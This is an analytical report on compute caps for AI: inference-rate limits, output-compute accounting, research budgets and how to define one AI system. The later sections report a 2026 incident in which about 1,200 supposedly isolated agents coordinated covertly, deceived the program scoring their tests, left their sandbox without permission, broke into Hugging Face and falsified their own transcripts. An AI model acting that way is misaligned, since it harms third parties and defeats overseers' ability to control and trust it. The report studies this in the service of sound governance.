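One copy's share of the cap would be larger if a regulator counted the chips' rated speed rather than the arithmetic they perform. Kimi K2.6 would need about 23 Cerebras wafers if it used one byte per weight and kept every weight on the chip. Cerebras rates each wafer at 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so 23 wafers total about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 3% of the cap. That is above Aguirre's proposed reporting threshold, but it would not slow the copy down, and the wafers could serve other users simultaneously.

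A cap could hold one copy to human pace only if it were extremely low. At 7 tokens per second, a GPT-4-class model uses about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, around a hundredth of what the consumer graphics card in Aguirre's 2023 footnote can do. A cap at that level would allow only one copy and would apply to ordinary computers. Under the same cap, a smaller model that needs a tenth of the operations per token could still write 70 tokens per second. So a limit on total operations cannot distinguish one fast agent from many slow ones, and any cap high enough for a useful service would also allow a very fast agent.

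Limiting speed requires a rule separate from the cap, such as a maximum number of tokens per second for each line of thought, or the minimum waiting time that Aguirre suggested in 2023. At 10 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take nearly 17 minutes instead of 10 seconds. The operator could still use the whole cap by running 18 million copies, so the speed limit would not reduce total computation. Most people who read a chatbot's replies would hardly notice such a limit, but anyone who uses an agent to write software would wait much longer.

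If such a rule set a minimum time between passes through the network, an operator could use speculative decoding to get several tokens from each pass. A rule that counted tokens would prevent this, but a developer could still train a model with longer tokens or have it split its reasoning into parallel threads. *Adaptive parallel reasoning* (Xie and Lian, 2026) surveys methods in which the model itself chooses when to split a problem and how many threads to run, including one whose development Lian co-led. How much time an operator could save by running threads in parallel depends on how much of the reasoning has to happen in order.

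### What extra copies and longer work gain

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents on the same tasks. Most of the comparisons use ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, an agent gets the documentation for a finished program that it can run but not read, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests score the new program, with 1 as the maximum. In a team, a lead agent assigns parts of the job to workers and combines their results. The workers see only their own assignments.

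The main experiments used three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, of which Sol is the strongest and Luna by far the cheapest. Either the lead waited for its workers to finish or it carried on while they worked. Some agents got only brief instructions, and others got detailed guidance to plan, write and then test the program. Samway and colleagues ran each set-up three times on all 200 tasks. These are the averages when Sol leads:

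| Set-up | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, brief instructions | 0.52 | $0.24 | 1.9 |
| One agent, detailed guidance | 0.58 | $0.38 | 2.5 |
| Sol team, brief instructions, lead carries on | 0.56 | $0.91 | 2.6 |
| Sol team, brief instructions, lead waits | 0.62 | $1.28 | 6.5 |
| Sol team, workers only plan, lead carries on | 0.64 | $1.24 | 5.1 |
| Sol team, workers at every stage, lead carries on | 0.63 | $2.55 | 7.6 |
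| Sol lead with Luna workers that only plan, lead carries on | 0.60 | $0.50 | 3.3 |

Extra copies produced better programs but rarely saved time. The best team scored about 0.06 higher than the best single agent, at more than three times the cost and twice the time. Almost every team took longer than the agent working alone. The few faster teams were all led by Terra, the middle version, and saved less than a minute.

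The costs also show roughly how quickly each set-up used computation. The single agent with detailed guidance spent about 15 cents per minute, and the two best Sol teams in which the lead kept working spent about 24 and 34 cents. These teams cost three to seven times as much in total but spent only about 1.6 to 2.2 times as much per minute, because they used much of the extra computation by working longer. Prices are an imperfect guide to operations, but a rate cap would still affect teams like these less than their total cost implies.

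Team size mattered less than the kind of work the lead delegated. Samway and colleagues gave a Sol lead 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers. When the workers only planned, which here meant running the original program to learn how it behaves, two workers raised the score by 3.2% over the single agent and sixteen raised it by 7.1%. Each planner ran the original about seven times regardless of team size, so a larger team gave the lead more information. When the workers wrote or tested code, the score stopped rising at four workers. Sixteen writers split the same plan into smaller pieces, and the lead, which still had to fit them together, checked the result no more thoroughly than it had with two.

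Teams of other models did not always do better than a single agent. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored no higher as a team than alone, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated work. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 6 points out of 100 on a smaller set of 30 tasks. Letting the workers message each other did not help any of the GPT-5.6 teams, and it lowered the all-Luna team's score. All these results come from tasks that one agent finishes in a few minutes, and the controlled comparison used at most sixteen workers, so they are weak evidence about how 180,000 copies would do on a problem that takes months.

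Parallel work can save a lot of time when a task consists of separate trials. SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on many cloud machines, had an agent improve a small neural network's training script by trying changes and measuring the results. With 16 chips, the agent ran 10 to 13 experiments at a time and took about 8 hours to reach the same result that took about 72 hours in a simulated run of one experiment after another. The ninefold gain is uncertain because SkyPilot has a product to promote and only simulated the slower run, but trying six network widths at once is clearly quicker than trying them in turn.

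The effect of longer reasoning by a single copy is harder to separate from other changes, as with the GPQA scores of o1 and o3. In the ProgramBench results, detailed guidance raised the single agent's score from 0.52 to 0.58 for 14 cents and about half a minute, a better return than any Sol team gave. Part of that gain surely comes from better instructions, since the agent made only about three more tool calls. Having one agent work longer is also limited by the time it takes and by the size of the model's context window.

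### When more copies stop helping

Some work has to happen in order because each step needs the result of the one before. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, argue that certain problems are inherently sequential, so that parallel computation does not shorten them. Computer scientists generally believe this, though nobody has proved it in the strict mathematical sense. For a job with a fixed sequential share s, Amdahl's law gives the most that N copies can speed it up:

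speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If a tenth of the work is sequential, a thousand copies finish 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million copies finish just under 10 times as fast. Doubling each copy's serial speed would halve the time in either case, apart from any wait for tools.

Under a rate cap, a job takes at least as long as its longest sequential chain divided by the serial speed, and at least as long as its total computation divided by the cap. Take a research project of 10 billion tokens in which the longest chain is 10 million tokens. At 560 gigaFLOP per token, a system capped at 10^20 FLOP/s could in principle write all 10 billion tokens in under a minute. But the chain takes 2.8 hours at 1,000 tokens per second, and more than 16 days at human pace. Regulators could therefore lower the cap more than a hundredfold without delaying the project, even at 1,000 tokens per second. At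 that speed, a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s slows a job only if the job can keep more than about 180,000 copies busy.

Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, examines whether AI research can do that in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, which he summarises in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026). Standard models of economic growth assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

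He therefore adds a ceiling to the usual model. Effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current methods can divide, coordinate and recombine. He calls these methods parallelization technology and gives Anthropic's software for teams of agents as an example. The effect of AI automating its own research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard prediction of an explosion in AI progress still holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself advances, the explosion comes later. If it rises only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

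Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. The first is that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about training runs, which can take three months or more, though they point out that developers can also improve an existing model without training a new one. Trammell's second reason is coordination, since a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results. Copies of one model also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

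Trammell also thinks AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with everything the others know and can share code and experiment records directly. He expects this could produce a large one-time jump in the number that can usefully work together. Nobody has measured the maximum. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents mostly duplicate work.

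A ceiling on how many automated researchers can usefully work on AI at once could make a rate cap ineffective. If the ceiling is 50,000, a cap that allows 180,000 fast researchers does not slow research. The same cap would start to slow it if better coordination raised the ceiling into the millions. Faster chips relieve Trammell's other bottleneck, the sequential part of experiments, and an aggregate cap does not stop an operator from using them. If Trammell is right, the case for a separate limit on speed is stronger.

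### Swarms, searches and reaction speed

The cap most limits plans that need very many copies at once and divide easily among them, such as looking for security flaws in every widely used program, testing millions of candidate designs, or sending a personal message to everyone in a country. Halving the cap halves the output per second of such work, whatever speed the operator chooses for each copy.

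A cap on inference rate does little about an agent that acts before its overseers can respond, the danger in Aguirre's analogy of the outpaced chief executive. An attacker inside a computer network often has to see how a system responds before choosing the next move. One copy running at 1,000 tokens per second can read the response and choose within seconds while using a tiny fraction of the cap, and so can a group of a few hundred agents.

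Even the group of agents that alarmed the industry in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was small by this measure. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from each other. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If each had written 100 tokens per second, using as much computation per token as GPT-4, together they would have used about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of the cap. The agents' actual computation per token is not public, but the group would have fitted under the cap even if it were a hundred times GPT-4's.

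Aguirre's earlier cap of 10^16 FLOP/s would have limited the size of the group if a regulator counted the group as one system. On the same assumptions, it allows about 180 agents at 100 tokens per second, or 17 at 1,000 tokens per second. Each of those 17 would still think about 140 times as fast as a person.

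## Why a rate limit does not bound total work

A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s says nothing about how long a system may run or how many systems an operator may own. The work that a group of AI systems does is

total work = rate per system × time × number of systems

and the cap fixes only the first factor. One system at the cap performs 10^27 operations in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days, and 3.2 × 10^27 in a year. At the corrected GPT-4 figure of 560 gigaFLOP per token, a year's operations produce about 5.6 × 10^15 tokens. If a person's workday takes 500,000 tokens, that is 11 billion workdays. Halving the cap halves the yearly total, but an operator who can wait gets the same work done in two years.

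A rate cap also does not limit the number of separate systems. A company could run ten unconnected products on ten clusters, each at 10^20 FLOP/s, and perform 3.2 × 10^28 operations a year. An operator could not evade the cap by splitting one system into ten connected parts, because Aguirre counts a connected network as one system.

The cap does set a minimum duration for a job. One that needs 10^27 operations from one system takes at least 116 days, however much money its operator has. That delay is useful if someone is monitoring the system and can still intervene.

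### The limit on the computation behind an output

Aguirre's other cap, 10^27 FLOP, comes closer to limiting total work because it covers all the computation behind an output, not only training. Keep the Future Human counts every computation whose result could have changed the output. If a model wrote some of the input, the computation behind that text counts too, and the same rule applies to that model's own input.

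An agent that works alone reads its own earlier outputs at every step, so each new output carries the computation of all the steps before it. Take a model that its developer trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP. Every output starts from that figure, which leaves 10^26 FLOP for the agent's own work. How long this lasts depends on how fast the loop uses computation:

| What runs in the loop | Rate | Time until the count reaches 10^27 |
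|---|---|---|
| One system at the rate cap | 10^20 FLOP/s | 11.6 days |
| One system at Aguirre's reporting threshold | 10^18 FLOP/s | 3.2 years |
| 1,200 agents at 100 tokens/s each | 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 47 years |
| One agent at 1,000 tokens/s | 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 5,700 years |

The last two rows use GPT-4's 560 gigaFLOP per token and exclude the tokens that the agents read. The rule would end a very large closed loop within two weeks, but it would have made no difference to a group like the one in the Hugging Face incident. An operator can also get a longer loop by choosing a smaller model. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP leaves 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which lasts 104 days at the rate cap.

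The count goes back only to the last time a person made a significant change to the input. If an agent spends ten days on a research plan and a scientist then rewrites the plan around a different question, those ten days of computation no longer count. The model's training still counts, because the same model is producing the outputs, so the system regains its 10^26 FLOP rather than the full 10^27. At the rate cap, one such change every eleven and a half days, or about 32 a year, would let the system run indefinitely. Clicking "yes, go ahead" presumably would not be a significant change, but a paragraph of new instructions might be, and Aguirre gives no test for telling the two apart.

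On this reading, the rule requires people to keep taking part in the work more than it limits the total. It also doesn't add up the computation behind separate outputs. If a million customers each ask the same model a question, the model's training counts in full toward every answer, but the answers' counts are never combined. Copies that never see each other's results likewise have separate counts. If a program compares their answers and picks the best, all of their work counts, because a different result from any copy could have changed the choice. If a person picks instead, the discarded attempts probably don't count, since Aguirre exempts trial models that people discard on their own judgment.

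The rule is strictest on AI systems that build their successors. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026. Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP writes the training program for the next one. Changing what the older model wrote could change the newer model, so the older model's training counts toward the newer model's limit of 10^27 FLOP. That leaves the developer only 10^26 FLOP for the new training run and its experiments. If an engineer's review of the code counts as a significant change, though, the developer can use the full 10^27 FLOP, and the rule becomes an ordinary limit on training.

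### Budgets for companies instead of systems

A rule that bounds total work has to cap the amount of computation over a period and apply to something that cannot easily multiply, such as a company or a country. The simplest version is a FLOP budget. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of 10^21 FLOP per month for each researcher or developer. Regulators could renew the budget every month, or only after an audit confirms that nobody used it for prohibited work. They could allocate it as time on a central cloud service, or have chips count their own operations and stop at the limit, which amounts to a metered licence. The governor in Aguirre's scheme already receives usage data and requests for more computation, so it could limit the total as well as the rate.

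A monthly budget of 10^21 FLOP averages about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than half the rated speed of one H100. But a system at Aguirre's rate cap could use up the month's budget in ten seconds. Barnett's other example, a limit on the hardware that anyone may own, bounds both speed and total work, which neither a budget nor a rate cap does alone. Someone with at most five H100s cannot exceed 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Caps this low would stop most commercial AI services, so proposals for large companies usually limit research rather than deployment.

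One reason to target research as a whole is that the final training run takes only about 10% of the computation that companies use for research and development, according to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* by felipecalerof. A cap on training runs would leave the other 90% unrestricted, including the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The post recommends a hard cap on each company's total research computation, a tax that rises with use below the cap, and a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

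The hard cap is for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as loss of control, where a regulator wants certainty about the quantity. The tax is for harms that grow gradually. It raises money and lets the most valuable research continue, but companies will be willing to pay more as AI becomes more profitable, so the tax will slow them less unless the tax rate goes up. felipecalerof also proposes a separate tax on deploying highly capable models, to slow job losses.

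Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that a tax on capital lowers wages when investors can easily move their capital elsewhere. He mainly criticizes a general tax meant to redistribute income. A tax meant to discourage one risky activity has a different justification, though workers might still bear part of the cost.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in permits, which might look like a compromise between a cap and a tax, to reduce emissions and give academics and smaller companies a better chance. felipecalerof doubts that such a market suits catastrophic risk. A ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, but an operation used for frontier research is not interchangeable with one that a startup uses for its product.

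All of these caps share another drawback, which felipecalerof calls the overhang. While a cap holds, chips and algorithms keep improving, so exceeding it gets cheaper every year. More companies and countries become able to do so, and whoever does it first gains more. A short pause may leave less time for preparation later, because progress catches up quickly once the pause ends.

### Shares of computation and Plan A

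Governments could also regulate the fraction of computation that companies use for research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that the United States require companies to use at least 70% of their computation to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

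Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, so the group would make companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the 25%. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would then pay for the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data, because otherwise an outside customer could do their research for them. Auditors with the same access as employees would check compliance.

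However, a fixed share amounts to more computation as a company's fleet grows. If the fleet doubles every year, 5% of it will equal the whole original fleet after a little more than four years. The group would adjust the shares as it measured how capable the models were becoming. It also admits that a constant share adds most of its extra time at low capability levels, when time matters least.

Another of its options would let companies use an AI model in their research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This would limit the quality of the automated workforce but not its size. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

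The same group's *AI 2040: Plan A* comes closer to controlling the total. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Countries hold growth to one doubling a year through tradable permits for computation. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo about the plan for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first verification equipment would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and that it would later add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data center. Kokotajlo puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%.

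Controlling the chips would make the permits enforceable. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centers that both can audit. The team thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The plan would also create a serious overhang, because the world would keep building data centers. Kokotajlo expects that if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computation, so he wants both countries to destroy the new data centers in that case.

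In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that limits on data centers do little about researchers who share ideas freely, and that someone may find an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that most of that progress depends on large amounts of computation. Another preferred a variant that restricts the supply of chips much more heavily and lets algorithms improve slowly. He guessed that this would often gain 15 to 30 years on its own, but gave no calculation.

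The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a looser approach. Regulators would first specify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would move its computation and staff toward deployment, safety research or defenses against misuse. The proposal would not limit research before then, and progress might still be much faster than today's. This approach would have little downside if the danger never appeared, but neither its thresholds nor mature tools for verifying an international version exist yet. IFP estimates that perhaps 50 people in the world work on such tools.

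### How much computation new algorithms have needed

All these limits on research rest on the premise that better algorithms need a lot of computation. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, tested this against the record. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining, the main phase of training, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in those models or their direct predecessors. For each one he went back to the original paper and added up the operations in all its experiments. He also noted how much hardware the researchers used. Some examples are below, with the time that one system at Aguirre's rate cap would need for the same operations:

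| Innovation | Operations in the experiments | Rated speed of the hardware | Time at 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.1 seconds |
| Transformer (the basic design of language models) | 4 × 10^19 | 8.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s | 0.4 seconds |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run part of the Transformer) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 6 seconds |
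| ZeRO (spreads training over many chips) | Negligible | 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s | Almost none |

Barnett then found that a limit on total operations equal to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of the 36, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips will not do much to slow it in rival countries.

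Losing half of all innovations may not be a small effect, though. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If the lost half were of average value, that would drop to about 1.7-fold, a noticeable slowdown. His conclusion is much more likely to hold for caps the size of those proposed for large companies. Aguirre's rate cap is 2,000 times higher than the rate of the hardware used by ZeRO, which used the most of the examples above.

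ZeRO also shows that the two kinds of cap restrict different research. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations in total, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers only had to check that they ran properly on large machines. A FLOP budget would not affect this work, but a hardware limit could.

The method has biases in both directions. Barnett counted only the published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, and his count understates the computation the research used. He also left out secret improvements at companies such as OpenAI, which may have needed more or less computation, and methods for training a model after pretraining, which may need less. Researchers with limited computing power would probably run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier, or run their chips for longer, so a cap might rule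 out less than his count implies.

The number of operations per innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed significant computation. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 10^24 FLOP on hardware rated at 10^18 FLOP/s. Caps at those levels might slow progress. They would be a thousand times lower than Aguirre's cap on total computation and a hundred times lower than his cap on rate.

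### Whether fewer automated researchers means slower progress

People made these innovations, and their thinking used no chips. When AI systems do the research, a limit on a company's computation limits both the researchers and their experiments. At 500,000 tokens a day and 560 gigaFLOP per token, an automated researcher uses about 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP a day. The experiments behind the Transformer took as much computation as one such researcher would use in about 140 days.

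Whether fewer of these researchers would mean slower progress depends on the feedback between AI and AI research. Chan and colleagues describe it with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labor. λ measures how strongly progress responds to labor, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Software then improves at a percentage rate proportional to A^(λ − β). The ratio λ/β, called r, is the return to research effort. When r is above 1, each advance makes the next one come sooner and progress accelerates, and when r is below 1, progress slows.

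Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and only one subfield's 90% interval lies entirely above 1. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

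In this model, if a limit on the company's total computation cuts the automated workforce to a tenth of its size, progress at any given level of software quality slows by a factor of 10^1.4, or about 25, and the 17 months become 35 years. That factor is unreliable because a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, however many there already are. With a ceiling like Trammell's, the cut might not slow progress at all.

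But even with the factor of 25, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. In this model a smaller workforce delays the explosion without preventing it, because software improvements alone drive the acceleration and computation does not need to grow.

A cap could prevent the explosion if it also lowered r below 1, and there is some reason to expect r to fall. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computation grew very fast, so their estimates may attribute to better ideas some progress that came from more chips. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower when computation is fixed. The average values give an r of about 1.4, which would have to fall by a little more than a quarter. Nobody has measured how far it would fall under a cap.

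They also list frictions that the equation leaves out. The one regulators could most easily make worse is scarce computation for experiments. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an explosion. A cap on research computation has much less effect if small experiments predict well what works at large scale. Barnett's early examples favor small experiments, but his trend points in the opposite direction.

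Data may also run short. The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present pace of progress, though models can generate their own practice material in fields such as programming, where a machine can check the answers. Long training runs and tasks that resist automation would slow progress further, with or without a cap.

Aguirre's rate cap affects this feedback only if regulators count all of a company's automated researchers as one system. They might, since the researchers would share code and results. But OpenAI's whole inference fleet averaged about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in autumn 2025, so even if the cap had applied to the fleet as a single system, it would have cut the computation rate by only about a sixth.

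## What counts as one AI system

Whether a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s slows a company's automated researchers depends on whether regulators add the researchers' computation together. Aguirre uses the compute causal graph to decide this. It gives sensible answers in simple cases, but his text supports several ways of drawing a system's boundary, and the resulting computation totals for the same popular service can differ by a factor of ten million.

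### The compute causal graph

Keep the Future Human defines the graph for one output at a time, such as the next token of a reply. The graph contains every computation that could have changed the output, back to the last significant human change. This includes data preparation, training, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), the model's own arithmetic, and computation by any search engine or other program whose results the model read.

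An accountant would have to include any earlier computation that could physically have affected the output, unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference. The graph is a set, so each computation counts only once, no matter how many copies of the model contributed.

The output compute is the total for everything in the graph. The inference compute rate is the increase in that total since the previous output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

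### A chat reply and a team of agents

Suppose someone asks a GPT-4-class chatbot a 500-token question and gets a 500-token reply at 20 tokens per second. At 5.6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, reading the question and writing the reply each take 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP. Training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 36 billion times the two combined, so the output compute is almost entirely training. The rate depends only on the compute each new token adds, so it is 1.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a ten-millionth of the cap.

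Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one output. If an output is a whole reply and the user takes five minutes between replies, the rate falls to about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

The chips usually batch this reply with those of hundreds of other users, as Ali and colleagues describe. The other users' chats are not part of the graph because, apart from small rounding effects, changing them would not change this reply. Rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and that order can depend on the batch size, so another user's request may occasionally change a word. A workable rule would have to ignore effects like this.

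Suppose an agent is looking for the cause of a software fault. It writes a plan, starts four sub-agents in parallel and waits. Each sub-agent writes 50,000 tokens in 500 seconds, at 100 tokens per second, and sends back a summary. The lead agent's next token depends on all four summaries, so its graph grows by 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP in those 500 seconds. The rate is 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, four times that of one agent, as it should be.

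The formula works less well if the lead agent keeps writing while its sub-agents work. All their computation then enters the graph at once, when the lead reads their summaries. If the lead's next token takes a hundredth of a second, the rate jumps to 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s for that instant. With 40 sub-agents, the rate would exceed the cap, although the team's average rate is about a fifty-thousandth of the cap. Regulators could solve this by averaging the rate over a fixed period, such as an hour, but the definition does not mention one.

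A second problem arises if the sub-agents use a different model from the lead. The output compute includes the training of every model involved, so the first summary would add perhaps 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by 500 seconds gives 200 times the cap. Aguirre surely does not intend this, since he also describes the rate as the computation used to produce the next output, but a legal text would have to exclude training explicitly. Ordinary products already combine models. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes Agentforce, a customer-service product that uses two or three models and a search to produce a reply in five to eight seconds. Agentforce starts copies of the models on a shared pool of chips when customers need them and shuts them down afterwards, so no particular group of chips corresponds to one conversation.

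### Ten million users under three readings

Under the definition, two users' separate chats have separate graphs. But Aguirre's shortcut of using the whole cluster's speed works only if every chip contributes to the same output. For a chat service, the shortcut attributes all users' computation to each user.

Other parts of *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) do not make clear what counts as one system. One passage applies the rate limit to a system of connected networks and software, and another applies it to a model's outputs. The highest tier in the paper's risk table covers "any model" that exceeds the cap. A regulator could reasonably read the limit as applying to each session (one conversation or one agent's run), each deployment (one installation of the model on one cluster), or all copies of the same weights.

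Take a service with ten million users who are all receiving text at 20 tokens per second, spread evenly over ten clusters. The total is 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, just over the cap. The same chips could instead run ten million agents for the operator's own purposes. The agents might pool their results, or they might all follow one plan without ever reporting back:

| Reading | Ten million separate chats | Ten million agents that pool results | Ten million agents that never report back |
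|---|---|---|---|
| Each session | 1.1 × 10^13, allowed | 1.1 × 10^13, allowed | 1.1 × 10^13, allowed |
| Each deployment | 1.1 × 10^19, allowed | 1.1 × 10^19, allowed | 1.1 × 10^19, allowed |
| All copies of the weights | 1.1 × 10^20, prohibited | 1.1 × 10^20, prohibited | 1.1 × 10^20, prohibited |
| The causal graph as defined | 1.1 × 10^13, allowed | 1.1 × 10^20, prohibited | 1.1 × 10^13, allowed |

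Counting each session separately would make the cap pointless, because no single copy of a model comes close to 10^20 FLOP/s and a swarm of any size would be legal. Counting each deployment separately would still allow the swarm if its operator spread it across enough clusters, and it would make it illegal for a company to serve all ten million users from one cluster.

Counting all copies would stop the swarm, but it would also stop an ordinary service that became popular enough. If ten million people each received text for 15 minutes a day, about 100,000 of them would be active on average, and the service would run at only about 1% of the cap. It would reach the cap if all ten million had an agent working for them around the clock. Counting all copies also makes little sense for a model whose developer has published the weights. If ten thousand unrelated organisations each ran it on ten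 H100s, the model would be at the cap and no one would be responsible for the total.

Only the causal graph distinguishes a chat service from a swarm that pools its results, because it works backward from an output. For the same reason, it misses the swarm in the last column. If an AI planner writes one set of instructions and ten million agents use it to send ten million voters a personal message, the graph of each message contains only the planner and one agent. The definition adds up the work that goes into a single output, but not the work that agents do on separate outputs under a shared plan. Mass persuasion and attacks on many separate targets can be organized this way, so a regulator worried about them would need another test, such as whether the agents serve one plan.

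### The Hugging Face incident

Each of these readings assumes that someone knows which copies influence each other. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI was wrong about this for roughly 1,200 agents it had meant to keep isolated. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate several projects to deceive the program that scored their cybersecurity tests. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

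The account comes from outside investigators as well as from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. According to InfoQ's summary, *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents pursued goals that they could not have achieved individually.

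OpenAI's 1,200 nominally separate systems were in practice one large group, and the causal graph would have captured this. If an agent acted on what it read on the board, its graph included the computation of the agents that wrote those posts, even those that never joined the attack. But the rule that doubtful cases count would probably not have helped beforehand, because OpenAI had not enabled communication between the agents, which looked like a clear reason to consider them independent. Regulators would do better to ask operators to show by testing that copies cannot reach each other.

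The records may not be reliable either. The agents found ways to falsify, edit or delete their own transcripts, which an accountant would use to reconstruct who influenced whom. Records kept outside the agents' reach, such as network traffic logs, would be better evidence.

The incident also shows the weakness of defining a system by its fast connections. Aguirre's permission scheme applies to chips joined by high-speed links, and he suggests giving each chip a list of the chips it may connect to. Agents that coordinate in text need very little bandwidth. If all 1,200 agents had each written 100 tokens per second and broadcast everything, they would have produced about half a megabyte per second, which a home internet connection can carry.

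This is a single case under unusual conditions. A security adviser quoted by TechCentral.ie attributed it to roughly 200 impossible test tasks, which the agents tried to get around. Nobody knows how often isolated copies would find each other in ordinary work. A better definition of one AI system would not have stopped this group, because it was far too small to reach the cap.

### Links that are hard to judge

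Operators also connect copies deliberately, and some connections are much weaker than others. With shared memory, an agent saves notes that other agents read later. If 5,000 agents in a company use one set of notes, each agent's next output may depend on any of the others, so the graph includes them all. A memory that stores one customer's preferences links only that customer's chats. But if a chat service kept one memory for all ten million users, their graphs would merge and the service would exceed the cap. The definition gives operators a reason to keep customers' memories separate, which is probably desirable anyway.

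Agents that exchange messages are a clearer case. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams of up to 100 agents work on one problem and share a forum. For one task, a team of 100 needed 40 H200 chips to run the model for 12 hours, and 100 H100s to test the programs the agents wrote. The test results affected what the agents did next, so the testing chips belong in the graph too. The H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so the rated speed of all 140 chips is about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 0.14% of the cap. Counting only the chips that ran the model would leave out more than two-thirds of this.

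All of the study's more than 8,000 runs used the same forum service, which physically connected them. Under Aguirre's rule on doubtful cases, the researchers would therefore have to show that one team could not read another's posts.

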